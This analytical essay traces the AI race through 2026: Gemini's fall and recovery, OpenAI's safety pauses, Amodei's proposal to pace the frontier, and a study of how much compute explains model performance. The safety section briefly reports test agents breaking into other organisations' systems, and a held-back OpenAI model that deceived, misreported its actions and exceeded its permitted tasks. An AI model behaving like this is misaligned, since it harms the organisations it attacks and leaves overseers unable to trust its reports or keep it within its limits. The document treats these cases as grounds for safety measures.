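The first Gemini came out almost nine months after GPT-4. Gemini 2.5 Pro, released as an experimental version in March 2025, was the first Google model with a good claim to be the best available. It led Arena's blind votes, and an upgrade on 5 June raised its rating by 24 points to 1,470, according to Google. The upgraded model scored 86.4 per cent on a test of graduate-level science, against 83.3 per cent for OpenAI's o3 and 79.6 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (Buntz, 2025, *New Gemini 2.5 Pro model achieves top-tier science and coding performance*). Google charged $1.25 per million input tokens, while OpenAI charged $10 for o3. Within a week of the upgrade, OpenAI cut o3's price by 80 per cent.

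That month Logan Kilpatrick of Google called 2.5 Pro a turning point, both inside DeepMind and in developers' opinion of Gemini, according to a summary of his talk from AI Engineer (2025), which runs conferences for programmers. He was promoting the model, but OpenAI's price cut suggests that Google's competitors took it seriously too.

xAI's Grok 4 overtook Gemini 2.5 Pro on Artificial Analysis's index in July 2025, and GPT-5 took the lead in August. Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November, and it went straight to first place, as the forecasting company FutureSearch notes. On 1 December Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff in a memo that the company was in a "code red". He postponed work on advertising and on shopping and health agents so that more people could improve ChatGPT. Google's managers had used the same phrase about ChatGPT three years earlier. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 ten days after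 Altman's memo, too soon for the memo to have had much effect on the model's training.

In January 2026 GPT-5.2 was first on a new version of the index, with Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro close behind, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked*. Google regained the lead in February with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* gives it 57 points, four more than Claude Opus 4.6, and reports that running the tests cost $892 with Gemini and $2,486 with Opus. But Gemini 3.1 Pro was behind two Claude models and GPT-5.2 at agent tasks, in which a model works through a long job using software tools. It also verified only about a quarter of the statements in The Decoder's own fact-checking test.

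### From first place to seventh

Gemini 3.1 Pro remained Google's best large model for almost eight months. In June, Artificial Analysis published version 4.1 of its index, which gave more weight to agent tasks, where The Decoder had noticed that the model was weak. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell from 57 to 46, although the model itself had not become worse (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

Competitors had also improved. On 17 July six labs had a model above 50: Anthropic with 60, OpenAI with 59, Moonshot with 57, SpaceXAI with 54, and Zhipu and Meta with 51 each. Artificial Analysis (2026) observed that only one or two labs had been at the top for most of the time since late 2022, and that four more had come within ten points of first place in six weeks. According to FutureSearch, Google's best models in August were about 15 points behind the leaders and outside the top 15. Gemini 3.8 Flash, released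 on 2 September, reached tenth place. Two days later Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Google seventh among the labs.

### Why Gemini 3.5 Pro never came out

Google sold small, fast and cheap models as Flash and larger ones as Pro. In May 2026 Sundar Pichai said Gemini 3.5 Pro would arrive in June. It was still in testing in July, and in September Google announced it no longer planned to release the model, according to CNA's *Google launches flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon for developers, businesses*.

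Google released four Flash models between May and early September. It had discarded several candidates for 3.5 Pro because they did not improve enough on Flash, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (Shao, 2026). A larger model costs more to run, so customers would have had little reason to pay extra for one that was barely better.

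It is harder to explain why the larger candidates were so little better. The Journal's sources pointed to compute. Changing a Flash model takes less of it than changing a Pro model, so several teams could try different approaches to Flash at once. Google also had more customers to serve. In the second quarter, paying developers used about 22 billion tokens a minute, up from 16 billion a quarter earlier. That is about 32 trillion tokens a day, more than twice as many as DeepSeek used to pretrain V3. Google said that its computing supply was still constrained, and selling TPUs to Anthropic probably made the shortage worse.

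A chip shortage only partly explains the missing flagship, because Google decided how to divide its chips. Given its size, it could have freed more of them for the Pro model by serving fewer customers or running fewer Flash experiments. Moonshot had used far less hardware to build a model that scored higher than Google's.

Google publicly defended its choice by praising Flash, which Pichai called the company's "workhorse" and said hit the "sweet spot of performance and cost". He had some evidence for this. On DeepSWE, which tests whether a model can turn a short request into a working change to an existing program, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 each succeeded about 74 per cent of the time, but Shao reports an average cost of $2.36 per task for Gemini and $11.84 for Opus. Google had spent the year moving researchers and chips into coding, and by April it had a special team for it, with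 Sergey Brin directly involved.

The Flash models' low price per token also understated the cost of using them. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same price per token as its predecessor but cost about 40 per cent more per task, because it produced more tokens and took more steps.

Critics thought Google was falling out of the race. "I really hate to say it, but…gemini who?" wrote Meta's Alexandr Wang after his company's Muse Spark 1.3 passed every Google model on the index. Wang was advertising a rival product, but he had a point, since a Google model that could match Claude Opus 5 at one kind of programming ranked only tenth overall.

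### Hassabis hands over

In 2026 Google DeepMind also lost several of its best-known researchers. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, reports that Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the Transformer who had already left Google once, went to OpenAI. He had co-led the Gemini project. John Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize with Hassabis for AlphaFold, went to Anthropic.

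On 5 August Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left too, after 27 years, to found Discovery Loop, a company that aims to automate research. Sanjay Ghemawat, Quoc Le and Oriol Vinyals joined him. The Next Web's *Google named the new boss of Gemini 4* reports that Dean and Vinyals had been Gemini's joint technical leaders, and that Pichai's message to staff did not mention Vinyals or Le, a co-founder of Google Brain.

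The same day, Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind. He became its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, and said he would spend more time at Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company. He told staff in a note that he believed AGI was close. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's technology chief, took over daily management as a senior vice-president reporting to Pichai. This left the lab without its own chief executive, after DeepMind's founders had spent years asking Google for more independence.

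Google presented this as an orderly change, and Nolan agrees that it formalised a move Hassabis was already making. Alphabet's shares nevertheless fell by about 5 per cent. Pichai told staff that Google had the talent, compute and distribution to compete.

Google had missed its June date for Gemini 3.5 Pro before the departures of 5 August, so they cannot have caused the delay, though the delay may have encouraged people to leave. Shazeer's exit is a more plausible cause of the delay, given his role, but none of the reports connects it to the discarded candidates.

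### Argon and Carbon

Google had mentioned Gemini 4 publicly in July, when it reported its second-quarter results. According to Lundy's *Google Teases Gemini 4 after Record Q2*, the model was then in pretraining. Work on the model that brought Google back therefore began before Kavukcuoglu formally took charge of the lab, though he had presumably helped to plan it as technology chief.

Reports give different dates for the first Gemini 4 model, Argon, partly because Google introduced it in two stages. Google announced Argon on 30 September for selected cybersecurity organisations only, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*. Developers and businesses got access two weeks later, probably on Wednesday 14 October. CNA dates that release to Wednesday 13 October, but the 13th was a Tuesday, and PYMNTS's *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices*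 puts the next model, Carbon, on Wednesday 28 October, two weeks after Argon.

Argon was good value. It scored 53 on Artificial Analysis's index, level with GPT-6 Astra and five points behind Claude Opus 5.5. Running the tests cost $2,407 for Argon, compared with $5,324 for GPT-6 Astra and $8,708 for Claude Opus 5.5, according to Artificial Analysis figures cited by the developer Simon Willison (2026).

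Carbon took first place on the Artificial Analysis index with 59 points, one more than Claude Opus 5.5 and two more than GPT-6 Astra. Its score is 18 points higher than the 41 that Google's best model reportedly scored in September, less than two months earlier, but the two aren't directly comparable because the September score came from version 4.2 of the index and Carbon's from version 5.0. Artificial Analysis introduced the new version, its most radical change of method so far, only the day before Carbon topped it, according to *Google má opět nejlepší AI na světě*, a report in the Czech business newspaper Hospodářské noviny.

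Several other models have scores from before and after that change. The first column of scores below comes from the October rankings published when Meta released Muse Wonder, and the second comes from Google DeepMind and Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026).

| Model | Before the change | Version 5.0 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | 58 | 0 |
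| GPT-6 Astra | 53 | 57 | +4 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 53 | 50 | −3 |
| Muse Wonder Full | 56 | 50 | −6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 53 | 49 | −4 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Not tested | 59 | |

The new version changed some models' scores by more than Carbon's lead. Argon lost three points while its OpenAI rival gained four, so the change did not favour Google's models in general. Carbon might well have led on the old version too. It scored nine points more than Argon on the new one, and a similar advantage on the old one would have put it at about 62, ahead of Opus 5.5. That is only an estimate, because a harder set of tests can widen or narrow the gap between two models.

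The models' settings are less of a problem. Developers let users choose how long a model reasons before it answers, and longer reasoning usually gives better results. Tom's Hardware lists GPT-6 Astra at "max", Opus 5.5 at "max with fallback" (presumably meaning that a second model takes over when the first will not answer) and Carbon at "high", which is Carbon's top setting. Artificial Analysis had also tested Gemini 3.8 Flash, Google's best model in September, at high.

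A one-point lead can come from a single test. Carbon ranked first on four of the index's nine tests, including AA-Omniscience, which rewards correct facts and penalises invented ones. Artificial Analysis gives that test 15 per cent of the total weight, so a seven-point advantage on it adds about one point overall. Carbon scored only 54 on it, on a scale from −100 to +100.

### Where Google still trailed

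The Engadget article *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon promises 'significant leap' in AI coding and cybersecurity* called Google's own results for Carbon a near sweep. In those results, Carbon was strongest in cybersecurity, at finding software flaws, judging how serious they were and repairing them. It did less well in outside tests. Tom's Hardware reports that Carbon was worse at programming than Opus 5.5 running in Claude Code, and behind Grok 4.7, Muse Wonder and Kimi K3.1 Pro at knowledge work.

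Bloomberg reported that Google's staff found Carbon weaker in use than on tests. That is a common complaint about new models, and it fits with Carbon's results, because it trailed on tasks that make up much of a programmer's or office worker's day. Visitors to Arena disagreed, at least about short answers, and ranked Carbon first on the site's overall board in the last week of November.

Google at first released Carbon only to selected cybersecurity organisations, and took part in the US government's voluntary testing of models before release. Everyone else got the model about two weeks later, around 11 November. By then Google had probably already lost the lead to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 65 on the index, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Willison had tested Fable 5.2 the day before Carbon's general release, and he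 gave Carbon the same request on the day it came out. Carbon therefore probably led the index for only about two weeks, during which most of Google's customers could not use it.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra then took second place, Artificial Analysis reported. On 18 November Google replied with Gemini 4 Neon, which scored 61, one point more than Carbon on a slightly revised version of the index, and cost about 17 per cent less per task. Google DeepMind's table for Neon shows it ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 (59) and GPT-6.2 Sol (57) but omits Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

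Google's descriptions of its models also show that a point or two matters little. In a slide that Willison reproduces, Google recommends Carbon for the "hardest long-horizon projects" and prices it above Neon, although Neon scores higher.

Google's position on the index since late 2025 was as follows:

| Date | Google's best model | Index version | Score | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 3 | 73 | First |
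| January 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro | 4.0 | Below 50 | Close behind GPT-5.2 |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 57 | First, by four points |
| June 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.1 | 46 | Well behind the leaders |
| Early September 2026 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 4.2 | Reportedly 41 | Tenth model, seventh lab |
| Mid-October 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3 | 53 | Level with GPT-6 Astra, behind Claude Opus 5.5 and Muse Wonder Full |
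| 28 October 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 5.0 | 59 | First, by one point |
| 18 November 2026 | Gemini 4 Neon | 5.0.1 | 61 | Behind Claude Fable 5.2, on 65 |

The positions can be compared over time, though they also depend on which tests the index included at each point. The scores are not a measure of progress over time, because they fell from 73 to below 50 and then rose again while Google's models improved.

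### What Google's resources could do

Alphabet took in nearly $120 billion in the second quarter of 2026, the same quarter in which Google missed its date for Gemini 3.5 Pro. The Gemini app reportedly had more than 900 million users. Google's models still did not stay near the top, which is evidence against the view that the developer with the most money and chips will lead.

A defender of that view could answer that Google's success contributed to the delay, because its customers took up chips that its researchers needed, leaving less compute for a new flagship than Google's total suggests. This is probably true, but it makes the delay a result of how Google chose to use its compute, and a developer with a lot of compute can still allocate it badly.

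Google's resources mattered more to its recovery. It could abandon a flagship model, keep earning money from search and Flash, and have the next generation ready within weeks of announcing the cancellation. Anthropic would struggle to do the same, since its revenue comes from its models and its growth slowed within a quarter when customers disliked some of them. xAI, starting from nothing, needed about two years of very heavy spending to reach the top of the index for a month. Google went from seventh place to first in eight weeks because it already had the researchers, the data centres and a model in training.

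The return also makes the summer's departures look less damaging than they did in August. Google finished Gemini 4 without Shazeer, Jumper, Dean or Vinyals, much as it had built the first Gemini after Shazeer first left in 2021. Some of them may have done important work on Gemini 4 before they left, so the next generation will be a better test of how much their departures hurt Google.

Google also began releasing models faster. Almost eight months passed between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Argon, but Google then released Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon within about five weeks. Hydrogen, its model for non-paying users, scored 54, more than Argon had scored on nearly the same version of the index three weeks earlier. Google credits part of this speed to AI agents that help improve its models, an explanation it had already given for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The faster releases did not put Google back in first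 place, because Anthropic and OpenAI were also releasing new models every few weeks.

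## Safety holds and the proposal to slow down, autumn 2026

Google's Carbon took first place on 28 October, two points ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had planned to release a stronger model, GPT-6.1 Astra, that month, but shelved it in September because of poor results in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developer and users intend. Google had earlier held back LaMDA, and Anthropic the first Claude, but neither company was then near the top of a public ranking. By 2026 the leaders were so close that a delay of a few weeks could change the order.

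### OpenAI's two pauses

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that several developers were testing broke into other organisations' computer systems. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that its coming model, Astra, had "critical" hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It expanded its testing and stopped internal work that did not meet stricter security rules. On 18 August it also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026); Axios put the pause at two weeks.

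Days earlier, Anthropic had insisted that its safeguards meant it did not need to slow down. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) suggested that this disagreement might put the two companies on different release schedules. But OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, so the August pause cannot have delayed it for long.

OpenAI paused again after an incident on 20 September, this time stopping training and evaluation of all its most capable models until 1 October. IANS's *Rogue AI threat* dates the incident to 2 September, but that is probably a misprint, since The New Indian Express' *OpenAI to train AI models without internet access* gives the 20th and says the pause lasted for the rest of the month. OpenAI released two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, within days of the incident. A developer can keep selling finished models while it pauses training, so a pause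 affects the rankings only later, if at all.

The new training rules may set OpenAI back more than the 11 lost days. It now trains its frontier models without live internet access and gives them stored web pages and simulated websites instead. OpenAI acknowledges that a live connection is useful for teaching models to browse. Anthropic has begun to restrict its newest models in a similar way, so it shares this disadvantage.

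### The model OpenAI held back

The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had dropped the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, in some tests did not accurately report its actions, and tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

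Reports differ on whether OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra or cancelled it. The Associated Press reported a delay in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (Gangwar, 2026) reported a cancellation and said people had expected a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without help. OpenAI's next Astra model, in November, was GPT-6.2, so in practice it skipped 6.1.

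*Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) gave OpenAI credit for the decision but argued that a private company should not be the one to make it. Nobody outside OpenAI could have required the hold, and the next company with a similar model may decide differently.

In November OpenAI made such holds part of its normal process. It introduced safety cases, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough for its next use. It also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to staff use and then to public release. These requirements "slow the pace of model releases", according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

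### Amodei asks the industry to slow down

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) on 12 September. Anthropic's founders had argued that a careful lab should be among the leaders. Amodei now added that the leaders should improve their models more slowly. He argued that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The summer's incidents had also convinced him that a more capable group of agents, behaving just as badly, could do catastrophic damage. He thought agents might be able to cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage within six to 12 months.

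He asked for three things:

1. Every frontier developer should give outside evaluators, such as METR, lasting access like that of an employee, so that they can check whether it follows its own safety rules. Bank regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks in the same way. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
2. Developers in democratic countries should agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
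3. Democratic governments should try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, including China, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify that each side complies.

Amodei believes that an extra year or two of study would greatly reduce the risk, though he was not asking anyone to stop training. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. Current models show plenty of it.

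Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis all publicly agreed with Dario Amodei the same day. Altman said OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators, while Musk wrote only "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan.

Governments were less welcoming. President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax and said that "whoever wins AI wins", a remark quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Amodei wanted to keep advanced chips from China and prevent Chinese labs from copying American models, so that China would not overtake the United States during a slowdown, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. The state-run China Daily objected that "a global AI-safety framework that excludes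 China is not quite global".

### The cartel charge

On 18 September four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies that make them, alleging that an agreement to slow down violated antitrust law and would make their subscriptions less valuable, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

Amodei had anticipated this legal problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering some safety discussions. Altman said that companies need not wait for one. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) had already argued that fear of competition law may deter labs from cooperating on safety even when this would clearly benefit the public. In June 2026, Felstead warned that the same law might prevent a coordinated pause (*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree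 to Pause?*, 2026).

The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that only rich, established companies could afford the rules Amodei wants, and that the rules might hurt open-weight models too. It also questions how independent the evaluators are. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but some of its funding came from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, for $1 billion over five years.

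Amodei had already answered part of this in August, in a post reproduced by The Code/X Archive. He noted that California's AI safety law, which Anthropic supported, exempts smaller companies, and said that Anthropic wants to limit the pace of the very best models without restricting those catching up. Such a limit would help challengers and hurt the leader, the opposite of what a cartel does.

His essay gives critics a better argument, however, because he promises in it that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If the leaders slow down together, each keeps its place. Whether the plan protects Anthropic therefore depends on where the limit is set, which Amodei had not settled in September. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed principles for a law, including "speed limits" on AI that improves itself.

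### The White House accord

On 29 September six companies signed a one-page accord with Trump at the White House. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Each company agreed to monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, have an internal team check those controls, hire an independent outside auditor, and have an independent board committee make sure that problems get fixed.

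The accord is voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no penalties and leaves open who chooses the auditors and what standards they apply, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026). It also sets no limit on the pace of development.

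The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The text says it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as NDTV Profit reports, but it does not commit anyone to doing so.

The companies kept releasing models throughout these weeks:

| Date in 2026 | Safety steps | New models |
|---|---|---|
| Early September | | Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-6 Astra |
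| 12 September | Amodei's essay | |
| 20 to 27 September | OpenAI's second pause begins | GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna |
| 28 to 30 September | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra; White House accord | Gemini 4 Argon, for selected organisations |
| October | OpenAI resumes training | Muse Wonder, Gemini 4 Carbon |
| November | OpenAI's new release rules; Amodei's second essay | Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 Neon |

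### A model of the race

Signatories at the leading labs admitted in a July statement to "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman had described that pressure mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013).

In one model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with a probability of 1 minus the winner's safety. Enmity measures how much the teams dislike losing to each other, from 0, where a team does not mind who wins, to 1, where it thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

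Suppose team A has a capability of 1.5, team B has 1.1, and both know it. If both choose full safety, A wins by 0.5 to 0.1 and there is no disaster. But B could cut its safety to 0.5, score 0.6 and win. With an enmity of 1, B would rather take any chance of a safe victory than let A win. A therefore has to cut its safety to 0.4 to match the 1.1 that B would score with no safety. A still wins, but the risk of disaster is now 60 per cent.

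With an enmity of 0.5, B values a safe victory by A half as much as its own. If A chooses a safety of 0.8, it scores 0.7. To match that, B would have to cut its safety to 0.4, which would give it a 40 per cent chance of a safe victory. Letting A win is worth the same to B, because half of A's 80 per cent chance is also 40 per cent. B therefore has no reason to lower its safety, and the risk falls to 20 per cent.

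The table shows the average risk of disaster under the paper's rules for teams whose capabilities are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 2.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Three teams, enmity 1 | 33% | 50% | 53% |

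Armstrong and his colleagues found that more teams and more enmity can each increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. If capabilities ranged only from 0 to 1, two teams with an enmity of 1 and no information about capabilities would run a 50 per cent risk of disaster instead of none. More teams can reduce the danger if enmity is very low, because the best of many teams is likely to be more capable and can take more precautions.

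The most surprising finding was that information about each team's position in the race also increases the danger. A team that knows it is slightly behind can win by cutting a little safety, and the leader has to respond. A team that doesn't know its position can't tell whether cutting safety would change the result.

Public rankings give real developers much of this information. In late October, only two points separated the top three companies on the Artificial Analysis index. If those points measured capability as the model defines it, companies this evenly matched would give up nearly all their safety unless enmity was very low. OpenAI instead held back a stronger AI system, so some part of the model does not fit what happened.

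The biggest difference is that the model's race happens once and the winner takes everything, whereas a real developer that loses first place can win it back with its next release. Safety also has commercial value, because customers want an AI model that reports its work honestly and stays within its permissions. Governments and courts can punish a careless company, but the model leaves out such penalties.

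Enmity between labs also varies in practice. Google owns about 14 per cent of Anthropic and would profit from its success, while Musk has spent two years suing OpenAI. Danger can also come from labs other than the winner, since the summer's incidents happened during testing. The model could therefore understate the risk from a careless lab that is behind.

The teams in the model cannot make promises that others can check. Amodei's evaluators would address this, because a developer that could see its rivals keeping their safety rules would have less reason to drop its own. But the evaluators might add to the pressure if their safety reports revealed how capable each lab's unreleased models were.

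### What the hold cost OpenAI

OpenAI was second to Anthropic on the Artificial Analysis index in July and fell behind two rivals in October. It returned to second place in November with GPT-6.2 Astra, about six weeks after shelving GPT-6.1.

The hold may still have kept OpenAI from taking first place. GPT-6.1 Astra would have needed to beat GPT-6 Astra by only three points to pass Carbon, which is plausible for a model expected to be a major improvement. But Carbon's lead lasted only about two weeks, so OpenAI probably missed out on first place for weeks at most. Some of the work on GPT-6.1 presumably also went into GPT-6.2.

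OpenAI's competitors were delaying releases too. Google at first limited Carbon to selected organisations, as Anthropic had done with Mythos. A company loses less by holding back a model when its rivals do the same, which is the best practical argument for the coordination Amodei wants. Amodei says Anthropic has several times given up large parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission, but outsiders cannot easily check how much it lost.

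Google's experience suggests that a longer gap would do more damage. Google went almost eight months without a new flagship, for reasons unrelated to safety, and fell to seventh among the labs. OpenAI also had ChatGPT's huge user base and could sell other new models while it held GPT-6.1 back. A developer that depends on a few programming customers might lose them in the same six weeks.

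## Computing power and the money to pay for it

Compute has mattered in every episode so far. OpenAI gave up being a charity to pay for it, and Anthropic sold shares to its competitors to get it. But Google owned more compute than any other company when it fell to seventh place in the summer of 2026, so compute alone does not determine who leads.

### A study of 809 models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure how much it does explain. The three MIT researchers gathered 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with each model's training compute and its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions. They then fitted one equation to all of them:

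ln(y / (1 − y)) = −21.1 + 0.79 × log₁₀(C) + period + developer + model

- *y* is the model's score, corrected for lucky guesses. The left-hand side is the score's *log-odds*, which is 0 at 50 per cent and rises ever faster as the score nears 100, because the last few points are the hardest to gain.
- *C* is the training compute, or 6 × parameters × training tokens.
- *Period* measures progress that all developers shared. It is 0 for models released up to September 2023, 0.70 for the next nine months and 0.69 for the nine months after that.
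- *Developer* measures how much better each of ten major developers did than small ones with the same compute in the same period. The researchers call this the "secret sauce".
- *Model* is whatever the other terms leave unexplained.

Suppose a model scores 50 per cent, which is a log-odds of 0. Ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, which raises the score to 69 per cent. Another tenfold increase costs ten times as much but raises the score by less, to 83 per cent.

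The other terms can also be converted into compute. Dividing the shared progress of 0.69 by 0.79 gives 0.875, and 10 to the power 0.875 is 7.5. So a developer in the last period could match an early model's score with 7.5 times less compute, or use the same amount of compute and score 67 per cent instead of 50.

The developer term varied far more. Nvidia and Microsoft, the most efficient major developers, got about as much from their compute as a small developer would have got from 61 times as much, a difference large enough to raise a score from 50 per cent to 80. Both mostly trained small models. Even within one company, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times more from their compute than those at the 10th.

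At the frontier, though, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 per cent of performance to compute. They compared the best model in their first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best in their last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The score rose from 30.2 to 84.6 per cent, and they divide the gain in log-odds like this:

| Source of the gain | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| More training compute | +2.9 |
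| Shared progress | +0.7 |
| The developer's own methods | +0.3 |
| The individual model | −1.3 |
| Total, after rounding | +2.5 |

GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 2 70B, a far larger increase than the 7.5-fold gain in shared methods. The negative figure means that GPT-4.5 performed poorly for the compute it used, by OpenAI's own standards.

Methods mattered much more for small models. Between early 2023 and the end of the data, the compute a major developer needed to score 15 per cent fell 50-fold. Across all 809 models, compute explained only 32 per cent of the differences in score, while almost half was specific to the individual model.

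### Problems with the study

The frontier comparison starts with Llama 2 70B, even though OpenAI released GPT-4, a far better model, in March 2023, within the first period. The comparison therefore measures the rise from a good open-weight model to a very large closed one, which exaggerates how fast scores and compute grew at the frontier.

Developers of closed models also rarely publish their training compute. For 16 models, apparently including GPT-4.5, Mertens and colleagues used estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai, which they acknowledge are very uncertain. To check the result, they repeated the analysis without those models. The best remaining model was DeepSeek's V3, and they attributed 1.5 of its gain in log-odds over Llama 2 70B to compute.

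That check contains an error. The study puts V3's training compute at 10²⁵·⁸, or about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, which would be right only if every token used the whole network. Because V3 has a mixture-of-experts design, the real figure is an eighteenth of that, or about four times the compute of Llama 2 70B. At the study's rate of 0.79 per tenfold increase, a fourfold increase would add 0.5 to the log-odds, but V3's score was 1.8 higher than Llama 2 70B's. In this comparison, better methods contributed more to the gain than extra compute did. The error may also explain why DeepSeek, which is known for getting a lot out of few chips, ranks as the least efficient of the ten major developers, at only 2.3 times the level of small ones.

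Compute also had a weaker effect among the 61 largest models from major developers, which matter most here. A tenfold increase in compute added 0.47 instead of 0.79, which raises a score of 50 per cent to 61 instead of 69. At that rate, the 5,000-fold increase explains about 1.7 of the 2.5 gain, or two-thirds.

The study counts only the compute used to train each finished model. In 2024, however, most of OpenAI's research compute went into experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). A lab that can run more experiments should find better methods, but the equation attributes that benefit to *developer* or *model* rather than to compute. Some of the secret sauce is therefore probably the result of having more compute.

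The data end in March 2025, just as developers were turning to reinforcement learning to make their models reason. Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models because they did not know how much compute the models used while answering. When they included these models, frontier progress depended less on scale, though scale was still the largest factor. The omission may also explain why the *period* figure did not rise between the second and third periods, since much of the new work was going into reasoning.

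So 80 to 90 per cent is probably too high. The study is good evidence that a developer needs a great deal of compute to reach the frontier, but it cannot distinguish between developers that already have it. By its formula, OpenAI is about ten times as efficient as a small developer, Anthropic nine times and Google six, but the margins of error for OpenAI and Anthropic are nearly as large as the estimates.

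### Who has the chips

Epoch AI publishes the best estimates of how much compute each frontier developer uses. It measures compute in *H100-equivalents*, the number of Nvidia H100 GPUs that could do as many 8-bit operations a second. One of Google's seventh-generation TPUs counts as about 2.3 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026). The table gives Epoch AI's figures for December 2025 and the range it thinks is 90 per cent likely to contain each true figure. The last column gives each developer's best score on Artificial Analysis's index in mid-July 2026, by which time developers had had half a year to use that compute to build models.

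| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | Likely range | Best index score, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 59 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 50 or less |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 60 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 51 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 54 |

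The developer with the second-most compute had the lowest score of the five, and the one with the least scored higher than two others. Five developers at one date is a small sample, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had been nearly level at the top of the index in January. Still, among the labs that had plenty of compute, having more did not mean having a better model.

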